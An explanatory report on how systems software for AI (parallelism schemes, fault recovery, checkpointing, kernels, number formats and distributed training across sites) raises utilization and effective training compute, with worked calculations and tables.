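# How systems software has shaped the pace of AI capability gains

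## What does systems software do for AI, and which quantities does it change?

Systems software for AI is the code that maps a model's computation onto chips, memory and networks. It includes the libraries that split one training run across thousands of processors, the compilers that translate a researcher's program into instructions for a particular chip, and the schedulers that decide which job runs on which machines. It does not include the model's design or training data. A developer who improves only the systems software can finish training the same model sooner or train a bigger one on the same machines.

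### Training a model and running it

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are built. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model.

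All of these stages consist mostly of multiplying and adding. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so running it takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the figure used in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022). Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many FLOP as running the model. As a rule of thumb, training therefore takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with a more detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed count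 of 4.06 × 10²⁵.

An accelerator is a processor built to do many floating-point operations at once. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Their speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 has an advertised peak of close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. No real training run sustains the peak, because the arithmetic units have to wait for data from the chip's memory, results from other chips, and earlier steps of the same calculation.

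### The layers between a researcher's code and the chip

Much of what systems software does is shorten those waits. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) describes the software layers Google uses for its TPUs, and other large developers have close equivalents.

Researchers write their models in a framework, such as PyTorch or JAX, as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. A compiler rearranges and merges these operations as it turns them into a program for one type of chip. The chip carries out the operations by running kernels, small programs that each perform one operation or several fused together. The compiler generates some kernels, and engineers write others by hand. A communication library moves numbers between chips, which must exchange intermediate results at every training step. The cluster scheduler assigns machines to jobs, which is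 hard because a large job cannot start until all its chips are free at once and suitably connected. A runtime launches the program, feeds it data and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the training state that let a run resume after a failure.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such stack, which Reflection used to train its open-weight model Beam. Reflection's training framework was derived from Nvidia's open-source Megatron-LM. PyTorch's compiler fused small operations, a public kernel called FlashAttention-4 handled the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, Nvidia's NCCL library carried traffic between chips, and a scheduler built on the open-source system Kubernetes placed the jobs. These layers can interfere with one another. One kernel, for a minor normalizing operation, occupied so much of each chip that it delayed the communication kernels. Reflection's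 engineers replaced it with another implementation of the same operation, which shortened each training step by 10% without changing the model or the data.

### From chips to training FLOP

Four numbers fix the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula to companies that must estimate their training compute under EU law. Utilization, in full model FLOP utilization or MFU, is the number of operations the model needs per second of training divided by the chips' advertised peak rate. Developers often have chips recalculate intermediate results because storing them would fill the memory. This repeated work keeps the hardware busy without raising MFU, and the Commission lets companies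 leave it out of their compute totals. Chips typically have twice the peak rate on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a run's utilization depends on which peak is used. Reflection divides by the 16-bit peak, as does *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure.

At 40% utilization, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). This is slightly less than the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

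| Utilization | Training FLOP in 100 days | Days to reach 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 200 |
| 40% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| 60% | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 67 |

Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilization for language models, so one developer could get three times as much computation as another from identical chips. Utilization depends on more than software, since slow memory, a slow network or a model made up of many small operations will also lower it.

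The time in the formula also needs correcting, because a cluster spends part of every long run not training. According to Erben and colleagues, hardware in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails about every 30 minutes, and one failure can halt the whole job. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time spent on training progress that the run keeps. It excludes waiting, restarting, and work lost because it came after the last checkpoint. If utilization covers only the steps that the chips execute, the time in the formula should be calendar time multiplied by goodput. Google's engineers use the term more broadly. Wongpanich and colleagues multiply the share of time for which jobs have all their chips, the share of that time in which the jobs make lasting progress, and the speed of the program relative to its ideal. The last factor is close to what others call utilization.

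Reflection published enough figures to test this. It pre-trained Beam for 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Utilization averaged 18% over the steps that ran, and goodput was 77%. Multiplying these figures gives about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two estimates agree to within 10%, which is close given that the inputs are rounded.

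The same run shows how much lost time software can recover. It needed 103 recoveries, and after a restart utilization typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal level. For the final 3.4 days, the engineers relaunched the job with fixes that included new alert thresholds, a different checkpoint schedule and better detection of failing hardware. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. That is a short period, but if the improvement held for longer, each day on the same chips would yield about a quarter more training.

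Software also limits how many chips a run can use. A model too large for one chip's memory cannot train until parallelism software splits it across many chips, and past a certain point, adding chips adds more waiting than computation. Keeping spares also reduces the number available to a run. Reflection gave its main run 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and used the other eight for lower-priority work until they were needed to replace failed chips.

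The utilization figure doesn't capture all of software's contribution. The research group Epoch AI broke down the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 and found that each year the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.7, training time by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Utilization, known for only 22 models, rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. But more chips mean more traffic and more failures, so it took better software just to hold utilization steady as clusters grew. In Epoch AI's breakdown, that contribution appears under the number of chips.

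### From training FLOP to capability

A FLOP total says how much arithmetic a developer did and nothing about how well the developer chose it. The second step supplies that:

effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer obtains per FLOP of training, relative to some reference date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines a gain in it as the factor *f* by which a new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, from *C* to *C*/*f*. The study's definition of a method includes the model's architecture, the procedure that updates the weights, and the division of compute between a larger model and more data. Changes to these alter what the chips calculate, whereas a faster kernel or a better scheduler delivers the same calculation sooner, so *f* stays at 1.

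In the worked example, a training method that halves the necessary compute turns 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Also raising utilization from 40% to 60% brings the total to 10.4 × 10²⁵. The developer has tripled effective compute with the same chips, and an outsider who sees only the finished model cannot tell how much of the gain came from each source.

Terminology makes this worse. Epoch AI uses "software progress" for reductions in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. This covers only the second step, which does not include systems software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides progress into the FLOP that a dollar buys and the performance that a FLOP yields. It notes that if performance per FLOP tripled each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022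 would take about 1,000 two years later. This division can leave out utilization and goodput, which fall into neither category if the buyer counts FLOP at the chip's advertised peak.

### Advances that fall on both sides

The division is less clear for some of the most important recent advances. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 685 billion parameters by Nvidia's count and uses 37 billion per token. Its training compute, measured in FLOP, scales with the smaller number, which looks like a pure gain in algorithmic efficiency.

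The experts, however, must all sit in memory, spread over many chips, and each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that in designs like DeepSeek-V3 this traffic can take up to 60% of training time without optimization. If a mixture of experts needs a third of the arithmetic of an equally good conventional model but spends 60% of its time on traffic, each step takes five-sixths as long as the conventional model's, rather than a third. Better routing software recovers some of the lost time. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) reports that replacing a single exchange among all chips with a scheme that first gathers data between machines and then distributes it within each one raised throughput by about 15% on groups of 16 devices.

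Number formats also depend on hardware. Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia's GB200 processes 4-bit numbers at four times its 16-bit rate, and the GB300 at six times. To use that speed, a developer needs the new chips, kernels written for the format, and a training recipe that tolerates coarse rounding. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers found that training broke down when they put all of the model's main matrix layers into 4 bits. It worked once they kept 16% of those layers at higher precision and changed how they scaled and rounded the rest. Their 12-billion-parameter model then scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. A later comparison of recipes, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), also found the higher-precision layers necessary. Nvidia's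 experiment tested accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the fourfold or sixfold speedup a full training run would keep.

Where such gains appear depends on how compute is counted. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters in use, so a mixture of experts shows up as fewer FLOP for the same capability. The Commission counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so lower precision shows up as more FLOP per second. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, would define the amount of work by reference to a conventional model at uniform precision. Anything that delivers this work with fewer resources then counts as efficiency, which Lu splits into silicon, number format, architecture and systems, while granting that the four interact strongly. This scheme prevents a redefinition of compute from hiding an engineering gain, but it is hard to apply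 because developers seldom train the conventional model needed for comparison. Plain FLOP counts are cruder, but companies can calculate them from records they already keep.

### What a developer does with the gain

A developer who raises utilization from 40% to 60% can train the same model with a third less chip time. This makes training cheaper, which by itself lets more developers reach an existing capability but doesn't produce a new one. The developer can instead keep the cluster for the full 100 days and use 50% more compute in a larger run, which affects how capable the best models are. Larger runs also depend on software in a way that cost figures don't capture, because a cluster that fails faster than it can recover will not finish the run, however much the developer spends.

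Finally, better systems software speeds up experiments. Research and development takes up most of AI companies' spending on compute, according to Bengio and colleagues, so most of the chip time that better software frees goes to experiments. Utilization is not the only factor, because researchers also lose days to queues for machines and to kernels that do not yet work on new hardware. When Reflection moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips, its engineers found that FlashAttention-4 gave incorrect results when one of the model's internal dimensions was 256. They changed it to 128, which the kernels supported better, saw no loss of quality, and had their experiments running again sooner. Counts of training FLOP don't include this kind of gain. If the experiments lead to better training methods, the gain later appears as algorithmic efficiency, with no record that it began in systems software.

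## How does software make thousands of chips train one model?

A large language model in training does not fit on one chip, so software has to divide the work among many chips and synchronize them. It can divide the training data, the model's layers, the matrices inside a layer or each sequence of text. Each method saves memory or time on every chip but adds traffic between chips. Large training runs combine several of these methods.

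### What has to fit in memory

Many developers update a model's weights with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. The gradient is how much the model's error changes when the weight changes slightly. In mixed-precision training, chips do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but keep a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost to rounding. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) calculates that storing these values takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 4 for each running average.

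At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 6.5 terabytes of memory, which would fill 81 of the 80-gigabyte chips Meta used. Training also produces activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses again. For GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues counted 24 gigabytes for weights, gradients and optimizer state, plus about 60 gigabytes of activations when 32 sequences of 1,000 tokens were processed together. Recalculating most of the activations instead of storing them cut the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but required a third more computation.

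### Copying the model and dividing the data

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, the set of examples used for one update. The chips then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

Google's DistBelief (2012) was an early large system for training one model across many machines. It spread a network over ordinary servers and ran many copies of it, each sending updates to central servers without waiting for the others. Google used it to train networks about 30 times larger than any previously described. But a copy often worked from outdated weights because other copies had already changed them. Most large runs today make all copies wait for one another.

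The usual way to average gradients is a ring all-reduce. Suppose four chips stand in a ring and each cuts its gradient into four portions. At every step, each chip passes one portion to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on at the next step. After three steps, each chip has the finished total for one portion. Three more steps carry the totals around the ring. Each chip has then sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the gradient's size. For *n* chips, as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, the figure is

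traffic per chip = 2(*n* − 1)/*n* × gradient size

This never exceeds twice the gradient, however many chips join. The number of steps does keep growing, however, and each one adds a delay.

Plain data parallelism saves no memory. In 2019, on chips with 32 gigabytes, it failed for models above 1.4 billion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, noticed that the chips were all storing the same optimizer state, and their system ZeRO gives each chip only a slice of it to keep and update. A ring all-reduce already has a moment when each chip holds the total for one portion. ZeRO stops there, has each chip update its own slice of the weights, and then sends around the new weights instead of the gradient totals. The traffic stays the same. Chips can also store the weights themselves in slices, but they must then collect each layer's weights before using them, once in the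 forward pass and again in the backward pass. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, the formulas in *ZeRO* give these figures:

| What the chips divide | Memory per chip | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain data parallelism) | 120 GB | 1× |
| Optimizer state | 31.4 GB | 1× |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 16.6 GB | 1× |
| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 1.9 GB | 1.5× |

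With the version that divides optimizer state and gradients, Microsoft could train 13-billion-parameter models without splitting any layer, and it trained a 17-billion-parameter language model, the largest at the time. PyTorch's equivalent is fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). The survey *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a further variant that moves the 32-bit numbers to the server's ordinary memory and runs the updates on its central processor.

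Slicing can also make better training methods harder to use. DeepSeek wanted to train its V4 models with Muon, an optimizer that helps models learn faster than Adam does but needs the whole gradient matrix for each update. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's engineers changed how matrices were assigned so that each chip received complete ones, and used up to 10% extra memory on padding to even out the loads. Like mixture-of-experts designs, Muon raises algorithmic efficiency but depends on new systems software.

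### Dividing the model itself

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. With eight chips, each holds an eighth of the columns of one matrix and an eighth of the rows of the next. Each chip can do both multiplications alone but ends up with only a partial sum, so the eight must add their results together in an all-reduce before the model can continue. Nvidia's Megatron-LM popularized this method in 2019 with a model of 8.3 billion parameters. The method needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or about 500 for a model with 126 layers, such as Llama 3.1 405B. The chips can do little else while they wait. When Rajbhandari and colleagues tried Megatron-LM on a 40-billion-parameter model spread over two servers, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak.

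Pipeline parallelism needs far less traffic. It assigns consecutive layers to different chips, which pass activations forward and gradients back like stations on an assembly line. If a batch goes through in one piece, only one station works at a time. Google's GPipe, from 2018, therefore cuts the batch into micro-batches that follow one another through the stages, which made it practical to train models too deep for one chip without changing the result. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches of equal length, the last micro-batch leaves after *m* + *p* − 1 time slots, and each stage has worked in *m* of them. Hence

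idle fraction = (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1)

With 16 stages, the chips are idle 94% of the time with one micro-batch, 48% with 16, and 19% with 64. Adding micro-batches requires enlarging the batch or splitting it into smaller pieces, and both have limits. PipeDream, another early system, filled the idle time by letting stages work with old copies of the weights, which took more memory and changed the training itself.

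Meta used a different remedy for Llama 3, an interleaved schedule in which each chip holds several separate slices of the model instead of one block of adjacent layers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A micro-batch reaches every chip sooner, and with *p* stages, *m* micro-batches and *v* slices per chip, the ratio of idle to working time falls to (*p* − 1)/(*vm*). For 16 stages and 16 micro-batches, four slices per chip would cut the idle share of total time from 48% to 19%, but the chips would have to exchange more messages. Meta also removed one layer each from the first and last stages, because those stages had extra work at the model's input and output.

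Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and 384 routed experts in each layer, and each token uses six of them. An expert that receives too many tokens can delay all the others, so DeepSeek adjusts the router during training to spread the load.

Long texts cause a separate problem because activations grow with the length of the sequence. Context parallelism gives each chip part of the sequence. In the attention step, which relates each token to the ones before it, a chip also needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, from earlier parts of the text. Later tokens take more work because they have more predecessors. To balance the load, Meta cut each sequence into twice as many chunks as there were chips and gave each chip an early chunk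 and a late one. The chips collected all the keys and values before starting the attention computation. This exchange grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the attention arithmetic grows with its square, so for long sequences the exchange takes little time compared with the arithmetic.

### Matching the mix to the network

Llama 3's main training stage used 16,384 chips. Eight chips shared each layer through tensor parallelism, 16 of these groups formed a pipeline, and 128 copies of the pipeline divided the data. For sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta added 16-way context parallelism and cut the number of copies to eight, which kept the number of chips the same. Utilization was 41% in the main stage and 38% in the long-sequence stage.

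The order follows the speed of the connections. Tensor parallelism requires constant exchanges, so it stayed inside a server, where the links were fastest, while the data-parallel copies exchanged gradients across the whole building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Meta's newer clusters, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone as to reach a chip in the same rack, 15 times as long to reach another zone and 30 times as long to reach another building.

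The data-parallel exchange can go over the slow links because it takes little time compared with the computation, as a rough calculation for Llama 3 shows. Each chip held 1/128 of the model, or about 3.2 billion parameters. Sending their gradients in 32 bits and the new weights in 16 bits came to about 19 gigabytes per chip, which takes 0.4 seconds over an otherwise idle 400-gigabit-per-second link. Processing a batch of 16 million tokens took about 6 seconds. If every chip had held the entire model, the exchange would have taken almost a minute.

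Newer hardware shifts these boundaries. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips with links of 1.8 terabytes per second per chip, counting both directions. When Reflection trained Beam, it split layers across chips and exchanged data between experts only within such racks. Its software could divide the attention and expert parts of the model in different ways.

There are many possible mixes, and an unsuitable one runs out of memory or leaves chips waiting. Meta wrote its own programs to predict memory use and speed before it committed to a configuration. Much of this software is now public. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how TorchTitan, an open-source framework, was used to pre-train a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters on shared European machines. Slow connections and the demands of the design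 had made this seem unfeasible.

### Hiding the traffic behind the arithmetic

Communication slows training when chips have to wait for it, so software overlaps it with calculation. The backward pass starts with the last layer, so the chips can start averaging that layer's gradient while they calculate the gradient for the layer before it. In the forward pass, they can fetch the next layer's weights in advance. Calculation and communication still compete for parts of the chip. Reflection, for example, found that a minor kernel was taking up parts its communication needed. For exchanges between copies of the model, Salpekar and colleagues built a program that sends data about as fast as Nvidia's standard library but uses 2 of the H100's 132 processing units instead of 4.

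Mixture-of-experts layers are harder, because an expert can't start before its tokens arrive. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a kernel that divides the experts into small groups, called waves. While the chip calculates one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. Earlier software overlapped sending the tokens with the first half of the calculation, and returning the results with the second half, but left gaps in between. DeepSeek fused all four stages into one kernel, so the chip doesn't have to finish one stage for all experts before starting the next.

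Overlap can hide all of the traffic only if calculating takes at least as long as sending. Let *h* be the number of values that represent a token and *d* the inner width of an expert. An expert consists of three matrices with *hd* weights each, and at 2 FLOP per weight it performs 6*hd* FLOP per token. The token travels out in 8-bit numbers and comes back in 16-bit ones, which makes 3*h* bytes. The condition for hiding the traffic is therefore

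peak FLOP/s ÷ bytes per second ≤ 6*hd*/3*h* = 2*d*

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *d* is 3,072, so chips do 6,144 FLOP of computation for each byte of traffic. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore needs 163 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. That is over three times the capacity of a 400-gigabit network link, but less than a fifth of what the links inside an Nvidia rack carry in each direction. Bandwidth beyond that brings little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for this ratio of computation to bandwidth.

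DeepSeek's kernel ran ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good software that does not fuse the stages. In cases with small batches, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning, it was up to 1.96 times as fast. These figures do not apply to pre-training, where batches are larger and overlap was already common. Running arithmetic, memory and network at full load together can also push the chip to its power limit and slow it down.

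### Keeping a run alive

If all copies wait for one another, one broken chip stops the run. The software then has to detect the fault, replace the machine, reconnect the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but interrupt training more often. If saving takes *s* seconds and failures come every *F* seconds on average, saving every *t* seconds means that pauses take up a fraction *s*/*t* of the time and repeated work takes up about *t*/(2*F*). The total loss is smallest when *t* = √(2*sF*). With a ten-second pause and a failure every three hours, the best interval is about eight minutes and the loss is 4% of the time. If failures came every 18 minutes, the best interval would be two and a half minutes and the loss 14%, not counting restarts. Engineers therefore try to write checkpoints in the background.

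While training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unplanned, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. Automation handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times. Training took up more than 90% of the time.

Later runs on a similar scale have done better. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% for a job on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 calculated from Llama 3's figures. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Some of the remaining faults can be hard to find because they corrupt the numbers without stopping the run. In the 32,000-chip job, Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions of this type to seven machines, sometimes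 after days of searching. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

Reflection's newer figures for Beam are worse, partly because it counted more strictly. Its goodput of 77% means that about five of the 21.9 days were lost. For 1.7 of those days, the cluster was doing other work. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, a typical restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, so 103 restarts would account for about 0.7 days. Most of the remaining time must have gone to repeated work and to restarts that took much longer than usual. This is consistent with the fact that part of the later improvement came from a better checkpoint schedule.

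Restarting everything after a failure takes up much more of the training time near 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting 16,000 chips took 17 seconds, that connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds, and that a full restart took up to ten minutes. They expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, so ten-minute restarts would leave 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

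Their solution was to divide 98,000 chips into 12 groups, each training a copy of a model with several trillion parameters. When a chip fails, only its copy stops, and the other 11 keep training. The repaired copy fetches the current weights from a healthy one while the others work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero and receives the total from the others, so its weights match theirs again. If all chips are idle for 3 of the 10 minutes and 11 of the 12 copies train during the other 7, the effective training time is (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%.

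| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | up to 16,384 | 419 unplanned in 54 days | over 90% |
| ByteDance | 9,600 | not given here | 97% |
| Meta, later job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 95–97% |
| Reflection, Beam | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 77% |
| Meta, full restarts | about 98,000 | one per 18 minutes (estimate) | 44% (calculated) |
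| Meta, independent copies | about 98,000 | one per 18 minutes (estimate) | 80% (calculated) |

The 80% is a projection from a single test in which the engineers shut down one copy. The stalls they measured came to nearly five minutes, and the three-minute figure assumes that fixes for two faults work as planned. With the measured stalls, the same formula gives about 72%. The result depends even more on the estimate of one failure every 18 minutes. At the rate of the 32,000-chip job, and with eight chips per server, a 98,000-chip job would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and full restarts alone would leave about 80%. The new method would still help, but by much less than the comparison with 44% suggests.

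Training with a missing copy also changes the calculation slightly, because each step uses less data. Meta's engineers trained small mixture-of-experts models on 500 billion tokens using 256 chips, and removed up to three copies at a time. The finished models were as good as those from undisturbed runs, but nobody has enough chips to repeat the comparison at full size.

After a small fault, restarting part of the job may be enough. *MoFa* (2025), which models the performance of pre-training, gives an average repair time of 141 seconds when the software restarts only a process and 307 seconds when it restarts the whole job.

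### Training across distant sites

The limited power available at any one site gives developers a reason to spread a training run over several. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest AI supercomputer grew from 27,648 chips in 2019 to 200,000 in March 2025, when it drew about 300 megawatts. On that trend, the largest in 2030 would have two million chips and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. But links between distant sites are too slow for ordinary data parallelism, which exchanges gradients at every step.

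DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) exchanges much less data. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then calculates the change in its weights. The sites average these changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model, from which all sites continue. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites up to 500 times less communication and successful tests with models of up to 10 billion parameters.

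But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight workers joined by slow links of 100 and 200 megabits per second. On the slower link, workers that averaged their copies every 100 steps spent 36% of the time calculating, and the model reached a perplexity of 18.65 (a measure of how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better). When they averaged every 1,000 steps, they spent 85% of the time calculating, but perplexity was 28.17. So DiLoCo lets a developer do more FLOP per day but yields less capability per FLOP, and the developer benefits only if the gain outweighs the loss. Links between a company's own data centers are far faster, which makes the tradeoff less severe.

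Independent learners also make training more resilient to failures. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated clusters in which several learners train without waiting for one another. At the largest size simulated, goodput was 80% with two learners and 99% with four. As a rule of thumb, a system with *M* learners has the same goodput as a conventional system with 1/*M* as many chips.

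*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest demonstrated training run over the ordinary internet, which produced a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute chips, and participants came and went during training. They exchanged heavily compressed updates at long intervals, and a separate mechanism checked the contributions and rewarded useful ones. The model was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. It has less than a fifth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, so volunteers remain well behind large developers.

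Companies with several data centers are better placed than volunteer networks to train one model across many sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) contrasts these networks with plans to split one run among ten one-gigawatt sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

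### Why extra chips stop shortening a run

A developer could not finish a training run in an hour by adding chips, even with perfect links and no failures. The updates must run in sequence, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. Extra data-parallel chips only let each update use a larger batch.

A larger batch helps because the gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the best direction. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so the model can reach the same quality in fewer steps. Once the noise is small, further averaging adds almost nothing. The critical batch size, *B*₍crit₎, marks the region where this happens. In a common approximation, a batch of size *B* requires

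steps = minimum steps × (1 + *B*₍crit₎/*B*)

If the number of chips grows with the batch and each step takes equally long, the consequences are as follows:

| Batch size | Steps (and time), relative to minimum | Data and computation, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| half the critical size | 3 | 1.5 |
| critical size | 2 | 2 |
| twice the critical size | 1.5 | 3 |
| four times the critical size | 1.25 | 5 |

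Doubling the number of chips at the critical batch size cuts training time by a quarter but uses 50% more computation. Beyond that point, a developer who wants a better model gains more by training a larger model than by training the same one faster.

The alternative is to keep the batch the same size and give each chip less work, which lowers utilization. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips with the same batch of 16 million tokens, each pipeline had 16 sequences per step instead of 32, and utilization fell from 43% to 41%. The loss would grow with more chips. The batch contained 2,048 sequences, enough for at most 2,048 pipelines of 128 chips, or 262,144 chips in total. Each pipeline would then have had only one micro-batch per step, and with 16 simple stages its chips would have been idle 94% of the time.

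The critical size tends to rise during training, as the easy improvements run out and noise makes up more of the gradient, so developers start with small batches and enlarge them. Meta increased Llama 3's batch from 4 million to 16 million tokens, and DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's to 94.4 million. At that size, V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens would take about 350,000 steps, whereas Meta had planned 1.2 million for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek also changed the model, the data and the optimizer, so it is unclear from this comparison which of them made such large batches usable.

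The size of a training run that can finish in a reasonable time depends partly on how much larger batches can get. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data will begin to hold back runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 500 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. It places a "latency wall" at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, where the unavoidable delays in each step would use up all the available time. Much larger batches could raise both limits by reducing the number of steps.

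## How do kernels, compilers and number formats get more from each chip?

Even with a fast network and no failures, a chip loses time waiting for numbers from its own memory. Kernels and compilers shorten these waits mainly by moving fewer numbers. Low-precision formats store each number in fewer bits, which also lets the chip calculate faster.

### The roofline model

A kernel's top speed depends on how much arithmetic it does with each byte it fetches. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave the limit as

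attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

On a graph, this limit rises with the number of operations per byte until it reaches the peak, then stays flat, like a roof.

An H100 performs up to 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers and moves 3.35 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. To reach peak speed, a kernel must perform about 989/3.35 = 295 operations for each byte it moves. Nvidia's specification sheet lists a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, but the chip reaches that speed only on matrices with zeros in a prescribed pattern, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025). For other matrices, dividing a kernel's measured speed by the higher figure gives half the true utilization.

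Large matrix multiplications can exceed 295 operations per byte. Multiplying a batch of *B* tokens by a *D* × *F* weight matrix takes 2*BDF* operations and, with 2 bytes per number, moves 2(*BD* + *DF* + *BF*) bytes. If *B* is much smaller than *D* and *F*, the weights make up most of the traffic, and the ratio of operations to bytes is close to *B*. So an H100 needs roughly 300 tokens per batch to keep its arithmetic units busy, which pre-training easily supplies. Generating one token at a time for a single user involves about one operation per byte, which limits the chip to 0.3% of its peak.

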